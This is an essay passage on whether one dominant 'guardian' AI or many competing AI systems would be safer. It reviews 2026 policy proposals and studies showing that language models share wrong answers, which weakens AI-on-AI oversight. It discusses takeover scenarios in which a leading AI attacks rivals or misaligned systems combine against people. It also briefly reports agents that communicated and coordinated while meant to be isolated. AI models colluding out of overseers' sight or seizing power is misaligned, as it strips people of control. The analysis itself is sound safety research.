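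Waiting may be better than either choice. In the original example, a century's delay reduces the chance of survival by 2 percent. If a century of research lowered the initial risk from 10 percent to 8 percent or less, waiting would be safer than building the guardian at once. Bostrom's concern about timing is a reason against waiting, since a black ball might appear in the meantime.

We can't get any of these numbers from history, because no world government has ever existed. Observing a guardian wouldn't settle the question quickly either. Even a guardian with a 2 percent risk of disaster per century would have a 98 percent chance of avoiding one in its first hundred years, so a century without disaster would be almost no evidence that the guardian was the safer kind.

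### What developers and governments want in late 2026

None of the leading proposals of late 2026 would create a single guardian. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, calls for laws requiring developers to assess risks and let in outside testers. Governments could block dangerous training, and companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI want developers to agree on limits that rise only as safeguards improve. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

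Governments have been vaguer. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) reports that after talks between the American and Chinese presidents earlier that month, Donald Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details. The Chinese account said that AI should always remain under human control.

All of these plans assume that several companies and at least two great powers will keep building advanced AI. They are closer to Deudney's idea of rivals who restrain one another than to a world government. Amodei's plan includes a veto over training, but each government could use it only on companies within its reach.

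A guardian could still arise without anyone proposing it, if one AI system pulled so far ahead that no rival could resist it. Millidge thinks this is unlikely in a close race. The leading system would have to double its abilities in much less time than its rivals needed to catch up. If training a successor takes three to six months and the nearest competitor is only a few months behind, the leader gets one or two rounds of improvement before it loses its advantage. Weaker rivals could also form a coalition against it, as European states did against Napoleon. Millidge notes that the security measures that stop a dangerous AI from disabling its competitors would also stop a good one, which is uncomfortable for people who hope for a benevolent guardian.

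## Whether many AI systems would fail separately

A coalition of AI systems can protect people from a dangerous rival only if its members don't share the rival's faults. The historical case for division likewise assumes that neighboring rulers don't all make the same mistake. Nobody can yet observe AI systems governing countries, but researchers have measured how often language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, make the same mistakes on tests.

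### The same wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong had picked the same wrong answer. It compared every pair of models on two public leaderboards. One, hosted by the company Hugging Face, had answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions. The other, Stanford University's Helm, had answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions.

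| Leaderboard | Models | Same answer when both were wrong | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |

The chance figures assume that a model picks at random among the wrong answers. Some wrong answers look more plausible than others, so even unconnected models can agree more often than chance, just as two students who forget to carry a digit get the same wrong sum without copying. Some matches are harder to explain this way. A Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9 percent of the questions that both missed.

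Newer models show the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84 percent of questions correctly, compared with about 90 percent for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98 percent of the questions, but the votes did not show which models were right.

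### Whether stronger models agree more

Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a measure that adjusts for the agreement expected from accuracy alone.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked more recent models which of two responses to a request was better. The errors of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, had a correlation of 0.56. Among five small models that anyone can download, the correlation was 0.20. For strong models, using different companies made little difference: the correlation was 0.42 across companies and 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models.

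Strong models fail together less often than small ones, even though their errors are more correlated. The three strong models were wrong on about 8 percent of questions and the small ones on 34 percent. Given the correlations, two strong models would both be wrong about 5 percent of the time and two small ones about 16 percent. But when one strong model is wrong, a second is also wrong about 60 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for the small ones, so a second strong model is less likely to catch the first one's error.

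Other tests found broadly similar correlations between different models. *SynthAVE* (2026), which concerns product data for online shops, found a correlation of 0.34 across model families. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found 0.59 when small models estimated unfamiliar quantities. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers whether one statement followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine models equivalent to about two independent ones. The same calculation for human annotators gave four to six independent people. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, while nine independent models would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one.

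*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports the highest figure, a correlation of 0.77 between the errors of older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google when forecasting 568 real events. This figure needs more caution because forecasters can have highly correlated errors without sharing a flaw. If two sensible people each give an event a 30 percent chance and it happens, both are off by 70 points. All three models also tended to overestimate the chance that events would happen, which is a better sign of a shared flaw.

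### Hard questions or shared blind spots

Models might also fail together simply because some questions are hard. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) tested this in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, using data from the leaderboard study. When they allowed for the difficulty of each question, much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

Adjusting for difficulty can hide shared failures, because Jo and colleagues had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model has the same blind spot, a question that falls into it looks hard, and the adjustment removes the evidence. They showed this by analyzing OpenAI's models alone, which seemed almost independent until other companies' models were added for comparison. On Helm, they concluded that the data couldn't settle the matter. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, models fell into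 two groups that seemed to reflect who had built them and how, so some of the similarity was real.

Measuring difficulty from outside the group of models avoids part of this problem. Kohli judged how hard questions were by how much people disagreed on them. On the main test, difficulty explained only about 7 percent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent models would have achieved, and no more than about a third in any of the more detailed analyses. Hossain and colleagues measured difficulty by the small models' errors, and the correlation among strong models barely changed.

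If all the AI systems fail, it may be because the problem was hard or because they had the same flaw. The cause makes no difference to the people who suffer from the disaster, but it matters when comparing AI systems with human governments, which would also have found many of the same problems hard.

### Why models resemble one another

Developers train their models on much of the same public internet and use similar designs and methods to make them helpful. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) studied preference training, which teaches a model to favor the kinds of answers people prefer. In one family of models, this training raised the correlation between errors made by copies of the same model from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one.

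This explains the similarity between copies of one model better than it explains the similarity between different models. When Hossain and colleagues gave three different small models a related kind of training, the correlation between the models' errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models from 20 providers and found little variety in how the models produced their responses. They suspect that developers have converged on similar data, designs and production methods, and that some train their models on the output of other models. A model trained this way can pick up the other model's mistakes along with its knowledge. Only a few companies build the strongest models, which probably makes the problem worse because each company's choices affect a large share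 of the systems in use. No one has worked out how much each cause contributes.

### Ten AI rulers

Suppose that a different AI system ran each of the ten kingdoms, with the same 5 percent chance of disaster per decade that the kings had. Suppose also that their disasters were as strongly correlated as the errors of the six strong models that Hossain and colleagues tested, at 0.44. In the variance formula, the bracket is then

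1/10 + (9/10 × 0.44) ≈ 0.5

With ten AI systems, the standard deviation of the region's loss would be about 1.5 percent per decade, compared with 0.7 percent under ten independent rulers and 2.2 percent under one. The ten systems would be about as steady as two independent ones, and adding more could never make them steadier than 2.3 independent systems.

The correlation between models' errors on a test is only a rough guide to how often they would fail together in government. On a test, every model gets the same question. Rulers of ten kingdoms would face different harvests, neighbors and diseases at different times, so their mistakes should coincide less often. Tests also measure common, minor errors, while each of the ten rulers has a disaster only about once in 200 years. Rare failures could be less correlated than ordinary ones if each came from a separate freak accident, or far more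 correlated if every system shared a hidden flaw or was vulnerable to the same attack.

AI systems in real-world use can influence one another, which models taking a test usually can't do. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had communicated when they were supposed to be isolated, and that many had acted together. Tieman and Markou also warn, though they haven't tested this, that systems that read one another's messages could magnify their shared biases.

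Hiring is an example closer to government, because an applicant rejected by one employer can try another, much as a refugee can try another country. Kim and colleagues simulated employers who used AI models to rank real resumes and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 employers using different models, about 20 percent of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3 percent if the employers had chosen independently. Some of these applicants were probably unsuited to the job, so not all of the rejections were mistakes. Still, being able to go elsewhere helps less if similar systems make the decisions everywhere.

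### Owners, instructions and replacements

Similar AI systems can still fail separately if they have different owners. A government that orders its AI system to seize grain can't give the same order to a system that another government controls. Separate ownership gives less protection against a flaw that every system shares. The test results concern errors of judgment, but many of the worst historical disasters began with what a ruler wanted.

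Giving models different instructions also helps them fail separately. Begin and colleagues gave ten copies of a small model different roles, such as skeptic or subject expert. This lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.60 to 0.44 without making them less accurate, although the ten copies were still only about as useful as two independent forecasters. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) reexamined a claim that models give nearly the same responses to open-ended requests. Much of the measured similarity arose because the models were answering the same request, though some remained after the researchers accounted for this. Changing the prompts reliably produced more varied responses.

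People can also deliberately pick models that differ from one another. When Tieman and Markou chose groups of five models this way, majority votes were slightly more accurate, with 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions compared with 12.7 for other equally capable groups.

Human institutions could do more, because courts, legislatures and inspectors can block a policy that every AI system recommends. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* recommends human review, checks based on fixed rules, and models with different training histories, because agreement among similar models can look like confirmation. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026), researchers replaced one of seven AI judges with an outside check on the answers. The panel's number of effective votes hardly changed, but its accuracy rose by more than ten percentage points in cases where the vote had been four to three. A single outside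 vote couldn't change the result when nearly all the judges were wrong, but an institution with a veto could block their decision, provided its members hadn't taken their opinions from the same AI systems.

There is a little evidence on whether people copy AI models' predictions. Spiro looked for signs that forecasters on the website Metaculus had moved toward the models' predictions after ChatGPT appeared in 2022, beyond what new information would explain, and found none. But the study could easily have missed a small effect, and these forecasters were more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to copy them. Officials who know too little to match the accuracy of their AI advisers might defer to them much more.

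Finally, people can replace a faulty model with another, which is central to Millidge's argument for second chances. This works only if the replacement doesn't have the same fault. In the tests by Hossain and colleagues, the errors of strong models and small downloadable ones had a correlation of only 0.07, so they were almost independent. But the small models were also wrong about a third of the time. A small model would therefore be a poor replacement for a strong one, though people could use disagreements between the two to decide what to check more closely.

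Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, argue that diverse teams of AI systems will make better discoveries than a single superintelligent one. Their example is stomach ulcers, which most researchers blamed on excess acid for decades while a few continued to suspect bacteria and were right. As with Columbus, though, a discovery needs only one dissenter with the means to pursue it, while stopping a disaster may take several, who need enough power to overrule the others.

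### If one AI system in ten were safe

The philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein make the most direct case for many systems in their draft *The Polarity Problem*. They imagine that each new superintelligent AI has a 10 percent chance of being aligned, with values that match humanity's. If one system defeats all the others, humanity has a 10 percent chance of a good outcome, but if many survive, about a tenth will be aligned and can advocate for humanity. Even if most are hostile or indifferent, people might keep some influence by joining a coalition, as small countries do.

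If each AI system has a 10 percent chance of being misaligned, the law of large numbers suggests that about a tenth of a large population will be, but only if the systems' values are at least partly independent. If every developer used the same flawed training method, all the systems might be misaligned together. The table shows how much this independence matters with ten systems. In the middle row, all ten turn out the same way half the time, as with the kings who shared an adviser.

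| How alignment turns out | At least one of ten aligned | At least three of ten aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 65% | 7% |
| Together half the time | 38% | 9% |
| Always together | 10% | 10% |

If one aligned system is enough to protect people, ten independent systems are far safer than one, though much of that advantage disappears if their failures are correlated. If three aligned systems are needed, ten independent systems are slightly less safe than one, because fewer than three would probably be aligned. So the argument depends as much on how many aligned systems people would need as on whether the systems fail separately. The test results are evidence only about whether they fail separately, and only indirectly, because two models can make the same mistake about Colombian law and still have different goals.

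Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that a long war among AI systems could kill human bystanders, and that if such a war were likely enough, taking the risk of a single system might be safer. Measurements of shared errors are little help in estimating the risk of war. Similarity might make it easier for systems to keep peace with each other, but also to combine against people.

Their draft also models whether several systems would survive. The leader ends up alone if it can prepare an attack before its nearest rival has caught up and built a defense. For example, if an attack takes 30 days to prepare, a defense takes 3 and the rival is 15 days behind, the rival is ready on day 18 and both survive. Developers who use similar data and methods are likely to stay close behind one another. This makes it more likely that several systems survive, but also that the survivors have the same faults.
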